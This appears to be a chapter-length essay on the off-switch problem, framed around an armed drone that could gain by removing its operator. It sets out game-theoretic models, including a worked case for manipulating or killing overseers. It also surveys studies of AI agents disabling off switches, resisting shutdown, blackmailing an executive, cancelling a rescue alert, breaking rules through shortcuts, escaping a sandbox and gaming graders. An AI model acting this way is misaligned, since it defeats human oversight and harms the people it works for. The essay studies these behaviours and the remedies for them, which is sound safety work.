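Real operators make mistakes. If the operator gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whichever answer is right, deferring is worth 0.7 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.3 × 40 × *e* = 7 − 19*e*. Deferring is worth more than zero, and remains the best choice, while *e* is below 7/19, or about 37%.

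The drone tolerates far fewer mistakes from the operator when it is confident. If it is 99% sure that the strike is good, acting alone is worth 9.9 − 0.4 = 9.5 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.3*e*, so it defers only if *e* is below about 4%.

| Drone's confidence that the strike is good | Value of acting alone | Value of deferring to a perfect operator | Defers while the error rate is below | Choice above that rate |
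|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −5 | 7 | 37% | Switches off |
| 80% | 0 | 8 | 50% | Either |
| 90% | 5 | 9 | 31% | Strikes |
| 99% | 9.5 | 9.9 | 4% | Strikes |

An agent defers less when it is confident or when its operator makes mistakes, and least when both are true. With an error-prone operator, a drone that doubts it should fire holds its fire, which is at least safe, but a confident drone fires over the operator's objection.

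If the confidence is justified, the drone is right to act alone, but it gains only about 0.1 points. With an operator who errs 5% of the time, acting alone is worth 9.5 and deferring about 9.4. If the drone is overconfident and its true chance of being right is 70%, acting alone is worth −5 and deferring about 6. Acting alone would then lose it about 11 points, and it could not detect that risk from its own estimate.

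Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that an agent should sometimes overrule a human. For example, an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. They also warn designers against making an agent more uncertain than the evidence warrants, because the extra uncertainty makes it defer more but achieve less. This loss grows with the number of actions the agent has to choose from.

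"The Off-Switch Game" acknowledges a further limit, which is that the human's answer is the robot's only source of information in the game. A robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide. If a new sensor could tell hospitals from barracks with 1% error, the drone would value the sensor's answer at 6.8 points and the answer of an operator who errs 5% of the time at 6.05, so it would no longer need the operator much.

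### Which mistakes cost most

The original analysis of human error assumed that people err less often when more is at stake. The operator allows an action worth *U* with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable operator. With β = 10, the operator would wrongly block a strike worth 10 points 27% of the time but wrongly allow one worth −40 only 2% of the time. Deferring would be worth 4.9 points, compared with about 1.9 if the operator erred 27% of the time in both cases.

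Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption, along with the assumption that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve. They treat a human who errs as a rational player who sometimes wants the opposite outcome, which works because the human has only two possible answers. The robot's best choice then depends on five numbers, whatever its beliefs and whatever the pattern of mistakes. These are the probability *p* that the action is good, its average value *g* if good, its average cost *b* if bad, and the probabilities that the human answers correctly in each case, *c*₁ and *c*₂. Deferring is worth

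*p* × *c*₁ × *g* − (1 − *p*) × (1 − *c*₂) × *b*

and the robot defers if this exceeds both zero and *pg* − (1 − *p*)*b*, the value of acting alone.

Under the formula, wrong approvals reduce the value of deferring more than wrong refusals do. Deferring is worth 5.25 if the operator refuses a quarter of the good strikes but approves no bad ones, and 4 if the operator approves a quarter of the bad strikes but refuses no good ones. If the operator approves everything, the value falls to −5, and the drone would do better to switch itself off than to ask. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, leads to wrong approvals.

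### When the agent can see what the operator can't

In the original game, the human knows everything that matters. But a drone over the target may see things its operator can't, and the operator may know things no camera shows, such as where friendly patrols are. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give each player only some of the relevant information. They find that the agent should sometimes bypass the human even when the human is perfectly rational and both share the same score.

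In the paper's example, an assistant has code that would delete some files. The human knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows whether the code is the legacy or modern type. All four combinations of version and code type are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
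| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human learns nothing about the code from being asked. The human's best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The assistant does better by running legacy code at once and asking only about modern code, for an average of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. It sometimes runs legacy code on version 2.0, but loses only 1 when it does.

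The agent can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. Between these cases, Garber and colleagues found examples where informing the human better makes the agent defer less. This can happen because deferring also acts as a signal. A human who knows that the assistant asks only about modern code can infer from a question that the code is modern. New information can change which signal is most useful, and therefore how often the agent asks. Letting the agent send a limited message first can also make it defer less, although an agent that can report everything it has seen can always defer without loss.

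The results are less reassuring if the human draws no conclusion from being asked, which is probably more realistic. Such a human can make worse decisions with more information, so even an agent that is trying to help could have a reason to withhold some, much like the drone that sends blurred pictures.

In the model, bypassing the human does no harm because it raises the human's own payoff, but it matters if that payoff leaves out something the human cares about. Garber and colleagues also assume that asking itself doesn't lower the payoff and that the game lasts one round, and they don't know how often their examples arise in practice. Still, the original theorem doesn't guarantee that an armed drone with better sensors than its operator's has a reason to wait.

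### A wrong idea of what the human wants

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when, unlike in the cases so far, a programming error makes the agent uncertain about the wrong things. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, an agent works out its goal from what a human does.

The agent can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with even odds, and only the human knows which. In one case in ten, a reversed sign makes the agent read the −50 as +54. The agent is still unsure whether the risky action is worth 2 or 54, but both are better than 1, so nothing the human says can change its choice, and it will treat an order to stop as a mistake. The error and the bad outcome occur together 5% of the time and lose 2.5 points on average, more than the human can gain in all the other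 cases.

An off switch does not help if the agent is free to ignore it. If the program obeys a stop order regardless of what it calculates, the human can ask for the safe action and stop any agent that tries the risky one. This earns 1 point when the agent works and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty agent can get around the switch, it will, and the loss returns.

Carey accepts that the earlier theorems hold when the agent's formula and starting beliefs contain no errors. But people need an off switch most when other safeguards have failed, and a mistaken formula may be why they failed. Carey therefore wants obedience to depend on an interlock, something much smaller, such as one verified module, that works even when the agent is wrong about everything else. Combining the interlock with uncertainty would usually help, because an agent that values the operator's answer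 has little reason to tamper with the interlock. The combination is weakest when the sign of the agent's formula is reversed, because the agent then has a strong reason to tamper.

### A benevolent agent with a settled goal

An agent may also have no doubts at all. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), a preprint revised after criticism from panels of language models rather than human referees, considers agents whose goal is *settled*. Such an agent sees no corrective value in being overruled, because it does not expect its overseers to teach it anything about its goal or catch its mistakes.

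A veto can then only reduce what the agent achieves. If the agent would achieve *X* without vetoes, and a veto has probability *v* and reduces that by *L*, the agent expects *X* − *vL* and gains from anything that lowers *v*. Clark admits that this is nearly true by definition. The more interesting claim is about agents whose settled goal is human welfare.

Such an agent cannot gain by wiping out humanity, because there would be no welfare left to promote. But it can gain by making vetoes rarer. It could do this honestly, by behaving so well that informed overseers have no reason to step in. It could also make itself too useful to interrupt, or control what its overseers hear. The overseers might still hold a veto but never use it, while people remained as well off as ever by the goal's own measure.

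Suppose vetoes reduce what the agent expects to achieve from 100 points to 70. Manipulating the overseers takes effort worth 2 points. It has a 50% chance of recovering 20 points and a 10% chance of provoking a crackdown that takes away another 50, so the agent gains 10 − 5 − 2 = 3 points on average. Killing the overseers would recover all 30 points if it worked, but the agent would lose its remaining 70 if it failed. If success and failure are equally likely, the agent loses 35 − 15 = 20 points on average, so it manipulates its overseers instead of killing them.

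With a 90% chance of success, however, killing the overseers gains 27 − 7 = 20 points and is the better choice. The goal protects humanity as a whole, but the overseers are a tiny part of it, so their main protection is the risk that the attack will fail.

Clark calculates how much the goal itself protects against manipulation. If manipulation destroys a share μ of each overseer's welfare, and overseers make up a share ρ of the population, the goal's total falls by a fraction μρ. Clark guesses that the leading laboratories and their regulators employ about 20,000 people, out of 8.1 billion, so ρ is about 2.5 in a million. Since μ is at most 1, the harm to the overseers deters only manipulation that would gain the agent less than about 2.5 millionths of the goal's total. In a community of 10,000 people with 200 members as overseers, this threshold could be as high as 2%.

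Clark lists several assumptions that the calculation needs. Welfare has to add up person by person, and the most the agent can achieve has to equal the population's total welfare. The agent has to manipulate only the overseers, and only they can count as harmed. If people lose something by living under overseers whom a machine controls, the whole population bears the harm and the ratio is no longer small. Clark accepts that the argument fails for goals that count this loss. It also fails if manipulation doesn't benefit the agent in the first place, and Clark doesn't estimate whether it does. An agent that behaves well enough to face few vetoes has little to gain by preventing them.

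The argument depends most on the assumption that the agent's goal is settled. An agent can be certain of its goal and still know that its camera misreads one site in ten. If it expects the operator to catch some of those errors, it has a reason to keep the operator that doesn't depend on how many operators there are. Clark includes this reason as an extra term that could close the gap, and excludes it only by defining a settled agent as one that expects no such help. An agent skilled enough to manipulate its overseers might have little use for their corrections, or it might be overconfident.

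Clark accepts the off-switch result, that an agent prefers to keep the veto if it is uncertain of its goal in the right way and its overseer is rational enough, and restricts the argument to exclude such agents. Clark nevertheless conjectures that current training normally produces settled agents, because "objective uncertainty is an architecture, not an attitude". On this view, an agent doubts its goal only if its designers represented the goal as unknown. Clark concedes that present evidence runs against the conjecture.

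Clark also gave eight language models the premises without the conclusion and asked what followed. Six produced the full argument in most of their answers, including the incentive to make vetoes rarer or weaker. The premises included the assumption that the agent saw no corrective value in being overruled, so the result shows that the models can follow the argument. It isn't evidence that these models, or any other system, have settled goals.

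### Does a drone trained on points have any doubt?

Russell's approach needs an agent that is uncertain about what its commanders want. A drone trained on 10 points per hit lacks that uncertainty because the score fully defines its goal, even though it may be unsure whether a shape is a missile launcher.

An operator has some value to an agent that is unsure of the facts. In the ten-target example, suppose one of the three refused sites is a decoy and trainers deduct 5 points for a missile wasted on a decoy. The drone still scores 70 with the operator. Without the operator it scores 90 − 5 = 85, so it gains 15 points by removing the operator instead of 30. Removing the operator would lower its score only if the deduction were more than 20 points. The operator's knowledge of decoys is useful to the drone, but the other two refusals still only lower its score.

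When trainers are unsure how to score a site, training a drone on the average of the possible scores gives it no reason to ask the operator. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an agent with no way of learning more about its reward behaves exactly as if the average were certain. If a site is worth either 10 or −40, with a weighted average of −5, the drone would leave it alone without asking.

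A drone could still learn to ask its operator when the score is fixed. In the simulator, each site would have a value of 10 or −40 that only the simulated operator could see, and the drone would receive that value after striking. After enough missions, the drone would learn to wait for the operator's answer, because waiting would score better.

The 40-point penalty has to apply whenever the drone fires at a bad site, even if no operator is alive to object. If the drone loses 40 points only for firing after a "no", it can kill the operator before the "no" arrives and score 100. If it loses 40 points for each of the three bad sites regardless, killing the operator and firing at everything scores 70 − 120 = −50. The trainers don't have to simulate a hospital or any other reason for refusing, because the drone only has to learn that refused sites are usually bad.

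The drone's trust in its operator would then depend on how reliable the simulated operator was. If the simulated operator erred 5% of the time, the drone would learn to ignore refusals whenever it was 99% sure it was right, while a flawless one would teach it to obey even when it was nearly certain. Trainers who want obedience therefore have a reason to make the simulated operator more reliable than any real one. But this training gives the drone a habit of waiting without an estimate of what its commanders want, so if the habit fails in a situation the simulator never produced, the drone has no other reason to ask.

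## Whether trained systems act on an incentive to remove their overseer

The ten-target calculation shows what a drone would gain by removing its operator, but not whether a trained drone would try. Researchers have tested for this behaviour in small programs that move around a grid and, more recently, in language models. The small programs acted on the incentive after enough training, but the evidence from language models is harder to interpret.

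### Small agents that learned to stop the interruptions

In September 2015 Armstrong described a toy world much like the later Camera Dropbox task. It has a hole, a camera and six movable blocks on a grid of 5 by 7 squares. Each block the agent pushes into the hole has only some chance of earning a reward, so the agent gains by blocking the camera's view and pushing in several.

*AI Risk Demos*, a web page about such models, reports that a standard learning program called DQN learned to block the camera after perhaps 100,000 attempts. DQN doesn't plan. It first blocked the camera by accident, earned more reward, and then did it more often. In a version closer to Hamilton's story, the agent can squash a simulated human in a far corner and then push in blocks without interference. DQN should learn this too, but slowly, because it must first reach the corner, squash the human and push in extra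 blocks, all by chance.

A program that searches ahead through a model of its world could find the attack without ever having tried it. According to *AI Risk Demos*, such a program might look safe as long as its model left out what the human does, then attack the human as soon as the model improved. More computing power could also lead to an attack, because a longer search could find it where a short one finds only the harmless plan. These are predictions, but they are a reason not to rely on good behavior in training.

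*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar grid with an off switch. An agent crossing a warehouse earns 50 points for reaching its goal and loses 1 point per step. Its route passes through a corridor, and half the time an interruption holds it there until the run ends at 100 steps. The agent can disable the interruption by pressing a button off the direct route.

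If the direct route takes 10 steps and the detour to the button adds 6, going straight earns 40 points half the time and −100 otherwise, an average of −30. Pressing the button first, which disables the off switch, earns 34, so the agent gains 64 points on average by doing so. Leike and colleagues wanted an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruption, so they also kept a hidden score that counted only uninterrupted runs. On that score, going straight earns 40 and pressing the button first earns 34.

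Leike and colleagues tested two learning programs, A2C and Rainbow. Both learned to collect the visible reward fairly well but did badly on the hidden scores in the group of tasks that included the off switch. They expected this because neither program could pursue an aim that its reward left out. Rainbow is based on Q-learning, which can be safely interruptible when a human overrides its action. That protection does not carry over here because the corridor holds the agent in place instead of overriding its action.

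*Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) reports the clearest numbers. Its agent earned 10 points for each step in a blue square and lost 1 for each step elsewhere. It trained for 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps. A simulated human walked around the grid and sometimes stepped on a big red button, which let the human steer the agent away from the blue square. The agent could go to the button and disable it.

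| When the human uses the button | Agent's score in a trial | Agent disables the button |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 9,967 | No |
| Only after training has finished | 5,655 | No |
| During training | 9,945 | Yes |
| During training, with a simulation and a gradual return | 9,967 | No |
| During training, with a simulation and an abrupt return | 9,758 | No |

An agent that first encountered the button after training never disabled it, although doing so could have gained it about 4,300 points. It had learned nothing about interruptions, and its policy no longer changed. When interruptions happened during training, the same reward produced an agent that disabled the button. A drone whose trainers never refuse a target might likewise ignore its incentive to attack the operator, but it would also get no practice at obeying a refusal. If it kept learning in the field, it could discover the incentive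 there.

Riedl and Harrison's remedy is a simulation. Pressing the button switches the agent's sensors and controls to a virtual copy of its world, where it keeps earning points while the human moves the real machine. The agent registered no loss of points, although it spent 263 steps away from its post or returning to it. The gradual return matters because an agent that regains control abruptly loses points on the way back. When the button was in a different place and there was no penalty for being outside the blue square, that loss led the agent to disable the button every time.

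The method requires a convincing simulation and an agent that cannot inspect or change its own wiring. For a real drone, the simulation would have to be a virtual battlefield that matches what its sensors would pick up, and building one is much harder than copying a grid.

### Language models that kept working

A language model can recognize a shutdown command without practice because its training text covers computers. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave thirteen leading models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, they warned each model that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

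When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell sharply to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when they made clear that it should allow the shutdown even if this interrupted the task, but only 2% of the time when they gave the instruction priority over "literally any other instruction".

Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, says the experiments included more than 100,000 trials and reports a higher maximum, 97%, even with an instruction to allow shutdown. He also reports that most models resisted more often when this instruction was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This is awkward for developers because the system prompt takes priority over the user's messages and is the natural place for a permanent rule about stopping.

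Palisade also tested a robot. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that instructions to allow shutdown reduced its resistance without eliminating it.

The main objection to the mathematics experiment is that the models faced conflicting orders. Schlatter and colleagues had told them to finish the problems, and Thorstad points out that the models had no reason to think the shutdown would do anything except interrupt that work. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tried clearer instructions on three leading models. Resistance disappeared when they explained exactly how the model should let itself be shut down. It also disappeared when they said the shutdown was meant to wipe the model out and replace it with a more capable one, which should have increased resistance if the model was trying to survive.

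A drive for self-preservation is therefore an unlikely explanation for the behaviour of those three models. Designers still have a problem, because a model that finishes the job whenever a case is unclear can override the person trying to stop it. Training that rewards only finished tasks would encourage this. Trainers could instead give the full reward for an authorised stop, as with the drone that earned 10 points for each refusal it obeyed.

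### The executive and the emergency alert

*Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, is best known for a scenario in which a model reads a fictional company's emails and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that afternoon. According to Perez, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

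A more extreme version put the executive's life at risk in a server room. Most models were willing to cancel an emergency alert that would have saved him. Lynch and colleagues called the set-up "extremely contrived".

This experiment comes closer to Hamilton's story than any of the grids, because a system acted in a way that would let the person who threatened its work die. It also shows that a system with enough general knowledge can arrive at such an act without first trying it by chance thousands of times. But the models got no points for cancelling the alert. The experiment tested how earlier training had led them to behave, so it can't show that a reward for results had taught them to remove people.

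Anthropic later looked for the cause of the behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4 was the first model family whose alignment the company assessed during training. Anthropic's shorter account, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, attributes much of the behaviour to Claude 4's alignment training, nearly all of which was ordinary chat with no examples of a model using tools as an agent. When the company repeated a scaled-down version of the training on a smaller model, the harmful behaviour fell only slightly and then levelled off.

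The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic traced the blackmail to stories about evil AI in the text Claude had learned from. If that is right, reward failed to remove the behaviour but did not create it. Correcting the rewards for a task would then not fix the problem, and a drone built on a language model could have a similar habit whatever its trainers rewarded.

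*Teaching Claude why* reports that none of Anthropic's models since Claude Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. The company had added training on situations in which a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking norms or evading oversight.

That is a company's report on its own models, and the scenarios were already public by then. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes an independent replication of the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario, with 48 runs in total. The models refused in both, although some answers in the blackmail scenario were cut off before the refusal was complete. The replication left out the emergency alert, and it concluded that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios.

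Models that do better on blackmail tests can still fail in other ways. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled material and coached whistleblowers while acting as agents.

### Rewarding one kind of misbehaviour

Training a model to break one rule might also weaken its restraint towards an overseer. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) examined this in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, using gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released for anyone to modify. They taught copies of the model a short constitution, with rules that included avoiding harm, being honest and never gaming an evaluation. They then rewarded both the copies and the original model for breaking the rules.

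One kind of training rewarded harmful answers when the request was written as a mathematics problem. The original model's rate of harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. Copies that had learned the constitution reached 60% in the same number of steps, but after 120 steps their rate was about the same as the original's. The other kind of training used programming tasks in which cheating earned points. On one set of test problems, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%, and the copies learned to cheat too.

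Khursheed and colleagues rewarded some models for harmful answers and others for cheating, and neither kind of training involved an overseer. Even so, every model rewarded for harmful answers took harmful actions more often than before in the agentic misalignment evaluation. The increase was slight for models rewarded for cheating. Training on the constitution had not clearly protected the models even before they were given these rewards, since two of the three versions trained on it already took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model.

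Before 92% of their harmful answers, the copies reasoned that their rules did not apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon", so they had not simply forgotten the rules. The original model, after the same training, reasoned this way before 34% of its harmful answers.

The experiment used one small model and deliberately artificial rewards. Rewarding cheating, the more likely accident in ordinary training, also seems to have had only a modest effect on the misalignment test. For a drone, the finding gives trainers a reason to fix a reward that encourages false reports, even if they can tolerate the false reports. Adding examples of good conduct may not be enough. When Khursheed and colleagues mixed rewards for following the constitution into the programming training, the models cheated just as much.

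### Current agents that receive a stop order

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven current models respond in a much more ordinary situation, when they are asked to stop during a computing task. The study inserted stop requests into 150 recordings of agents at work. It used six wordings, each at ten points in every recording, for a total of 63,000 tests across the seven models. The models could check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from their authorised operator.

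The models almost always complied. They failed to stop in 0.8% of tests based on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, and in 3.6% based on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. In real conversations between developers and an AI assistant, the rate was 1.4%. In an earlier, smaller set of tests without the signature check, the models carried on far more often. The researchers also planted false stop requests, which the agent was supposed to ignore, in files it read during its work.

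| Model, on Terminal-Bench 2 | Carried on, signature check available | Carried on, no signature check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
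| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 appears to resist stop requests without the signature check and to obey all of them with it. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly everyone, including whoever had planted the false requests. A model may therefore refuse often because it is cautious about strangers, or rarely because it is gullible. Perez describes an agent in another study that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had copied the owner's display name. Trainers who reward a drone for every stop, whoever orders it, would also teach it to stop when an enemy orders it to.

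In the developer conversations, about 61% of the failures to stop came after the model had checked the signature and confirmed that the request was genuine, so doubt about the sender cannot explain all of these failures. Kimi K3 verified one shutdown request and then postponed it because a finished repair was "unsubmitted". It treated a warning about its computing budget, which included an order to stop, as a reason to work faster.

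A separate model classified the agents' explanations. In the developer conversations, the agent put the task first in 26% of the failures and called the request suspicious in 21%. In another 18.5%, it agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing, which looks more like a clumsy answer than resistance. In the software repairs, the agent gave no reason in half of the failures. The reasons a model writes may also differ from what caused its behaviour, so these figures are only a rough guide.

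An agent that puts an unfinished task ahead of a genuine stop order behaves as one would expect if it had been rewarded for finishing tasks. But most of these agents only ignored the order and kept working. Hudson's method relies on the fact that an agent that can ignore an order has no need to attack the person giving it. Because these agents could easily ignore the order, the test cannot show what they would do if they could not ignore the operator's orders.

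### When the permitted route is closed

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) changed the incentive and tested ten models on seven workplace tasks, such as keeping a cloud service running on a short budget or preserving a training run before a cost-control system ended it. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that usually broke the rules. The shortcuts included taking another team's credits and interfering with shutdown controls.

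The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of those cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The rate depended heavily on what the shortcut was good for:

| Version of the task | Runs in which a model took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 1.9% |
| The same, with the task described as critical | 1.9% |
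| Rules about the shortcut left vague | 6.7% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 17.6% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 0.5% |

The difference between the last two rows is the best evidence here that models respond to an incentive. The models had the same permission in both, but they almost stopped using the shortcut when it no longer helped. Describing the task as critical had no effect, so the models were responding more to what the shortcut could achieve than to pressure in the instructions.

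The blocked version most resembles an operator's refusal, which closes the only permitted way to earn points from a target. In one task, the models were 500 credits short and had no authorised way to cover the shortfall. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Across all the tasks, a review of the transcripts confirmed 83 cases in which a model used the shortcut to finish its job. In 89% of these cases the model had tried the official route first, and in 83% it had opened the relevant rules before breaking them.

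None of the tasks gave the models a person to harm, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no sign of coherent planning against the user. A forbidden transfer of credits is also very different from an attack on an operator. But the results do suggest a simple precaution, which is to give models an approved way to report that they are stuck. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models, this reduced the shortcut rate in the blocked version from 13 out of 18 to 4 out of 18. A reminder of the rules worked equally well. A drone could similarly complete its task by recording a refused target and moving on, if its trainers counted that as success.

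### Contrived tests and models that recognise them

Perez accepts that the laboratory dilemmas are stylised, that models often suspect a test, and that nobody knows how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. He contrasts the high rates in the blackmail and mathematics experiments with a benchmark of realistic, harmless situations, in which models resisted shutdown about 16% of the time. Resisting shutdown was among the least common kinds of misbehaviour in the benchmark, and less common than cutting corners to save effort, at 26%.

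The 96% figure comes from a contrived scenario, which is a good reason not to treat it as a forecast but a weaker reason to doubt that a particular design is dangerous. Somebody could build a weapon that earns points for hits and has a single operator with a veto, even though that situation is also narrow and artificial. Designers would need to test it directly, because they would learn little from an average over office tasks.

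A model may also behave badly because a story seems to call for a villain. Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail supports this objection, since the model had learned from stories about evil AI and was in a situation that resembled one. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by placing the temptation in files and tools and giving the model no fictional character to play. The shortcuts became rare but did not disappear. Whether the model is playing a part also matters little to the person at risk, unless it would behave differently when the danger is real.

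Models may behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs that the model recognised the test in only 11 of 1,680 transcripts, and it behaved properly in ten of those. However, models may notice more than they write down. Biyani and colleagues found that outside judges had more trouble recognising tests built from real developers' conversations, which makes the low rates in those tests more informative.

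An AI system that thinks it is being tested can also do harm it would otherwise avoid. Khursheed and colleagues cite a recent incident in which a Claude model kept attacking real targets while arguing that they were simulated. An armed drone trained entirely in a simulator would have plenty of reason to make the same mistake.

Another of Leike and colleagues' grids tests whether an agent behaves differently when it is watched. One square costs the agent points only when a supervisor is present, and the agent can always see whether one is. It scores highest by avoiding the square when supervised and stepping on it otherwise. To avoid teaching this, trainers have to apply the penalty whether or not the agent can tell that somebody is watching, just as the drone's penalty for hitting a bad site has to apply even when its operator is dead.

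### Does reward become the goal?

The researcher Alex Turner has argued that reward shapes an agent's habits without becoming the agent's goal. Earning 10 points for hitting a missile site strengthens whatever led the drone to hit it. That might be a tendency to fly towards radar dishes and fire, or a search for whatever earns points. The training score doesn't show which, just as it doesn't show whether the drone aims for approved hits or hits of any kind.

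On this view, the 30 points that the drone could gain by removing its operator do not by themselves cause it to act. The agent that encountered Riedl and Harrison's button only after training fits this view well, as it passed up thousands of points on every trial. But a habit can be dangerous too. The agent that had practised disabling the button would keep disabling it whether or not it had any idea of reward, and a drone that had practised attacking its operator in a simulator could likewise keep attacking.

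Thorstad raises a related difficulty for arguments like Omohundro's. Even an agent that pursues goals may have several, and some, such as respecting people's wishes, may count against resisting shutdown. So the agent may not choose survival overall just because survival is useful for one goal. This objection applies better to a broadly trained language model than to a drone that has only ever earned points for hitting targets.

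Some evidence suggests that training can make models act on what they believe their graders prefer. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tests for this by training a model on invented documents so that it believes its graders prefer one thing, repeating the process with the opposite belief, and comparing the model's behavior. A model that ignores its graders' preferences should behave the same both times. The difference grew on some programming and alignment tasks over the course of OpenAI's reinforcement learning for o3. Training versions of gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in their rewards also increased the difference.

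Some intermediate versions of o3 reasoned openly about satisfying a grader at the user's expense. The published transcripts are hand-picked, and that training run included no safety training. The measurements are better evidence, but they show a change only on some tasks. Also, a model that adapts to its grader's preferences will not necessarily try to disable the grader.

A more serious case occurred outside a planned experiment. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Perez recounts that the agents found a way to communicate and left the test environment, and that about 700 of them attacked systems at the company Hugging Face. Outside investigators concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the program scoring them worked.

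This fits the idea that the score had become a goal. It also fits Turner's view, if earlier training had rewarded the agents for working out how graders operate and they did so again out of habit. Either way, the agents broke into a real company's systems to get information about the scorer, but they did not try to remove a supervisor.

The two views lead to different priorities in training a drone. If reward mainly builds habits, trainers should watch which actions earn points in the simulator, because one rewarded attack on the operator could matter more than a theoretical incentive that the drone never discovers. They should also have the drone practise obeying refusals many times. If the drone comes to pursue the score itself, good habits are not enough, because it may look for new ways to earn points that the rules allow. The trainers would have to make sure that removing the operator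 gains the drone nothing, even in situations the simulator never produced, and put the weapon behind an interlock in case they had missed a situation.

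## Whether a human approval or veto is a real decision

An interlock can hold a weapon until the operator approves, but it cannot check that the operator has looked at the target. Every design so far relies on the operator to notice when a site is next to a hospital and refuse it. If the operator approves every target, the drone in the ten-target example gains nothing by killing the operator, but the hospital is no safer than it would be without one.

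### Consent and exception

Researchers who study how people work with machines call an approval-required design *management by consent* and a veto-only design *management by exception*. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's scale of automation runs from level 1, where the person does everything, to level 10, where the computer acts without regard to the person. Management by consent is level 5, where the computer proposes an action and carries it out if the person agrees. Management by exception is level 6, where the computer acts unless the person objects within a limited time. Moving from level 5 to level 6 gives the drone its incentive to remove the operator.

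Management by exception also makes it hard for the operator to know when to object. An air traffic controller who overrules a pilot early may interfere with a flight that would have sorted itself out, but one who waits for clearer evidence may have too little time left to separate the aircraft. Dekker and Woods call this the dilemma of management by exception in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*. To study it, they briefed working controllers, pilots and dispatchers on a proposed system in which aircraft would choose more of their own routes and controllers would handle only the exceptions. Airline pilots tend to prefer management by consent because it keeps them in control, though they lean towards management by exception when they are busy or the task matters little.

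### Pilots and drone operators

A person's approval is not a real decision if they have not understood what they are approving. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. In each descent, either the instruction contained incompatible goals or the aircraft's automation began to carry it out wrongly. The pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation proceed, especially when they were short of time. They did particularly badly with the second kind of conflict. A drone operator could make the same mistake by approving the right target without noticing that the drone has chosen an approach that endangers the building next door.

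In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell tested four versions of drone-control software on 12 people, including students, reserve-officer trainees and serving military personnel. Each person supervised four simulated armed drones attacking air defences on a fixed timetable. In three versions, the operator had to arm and fire the weapons, with varying amounts of help in managing the schedule. The fourth version armed and fired by itself when preset rules were met, after giving the operator up to 30 seconds to veto each action. Operators who had only this veto showed signs of automation bias.

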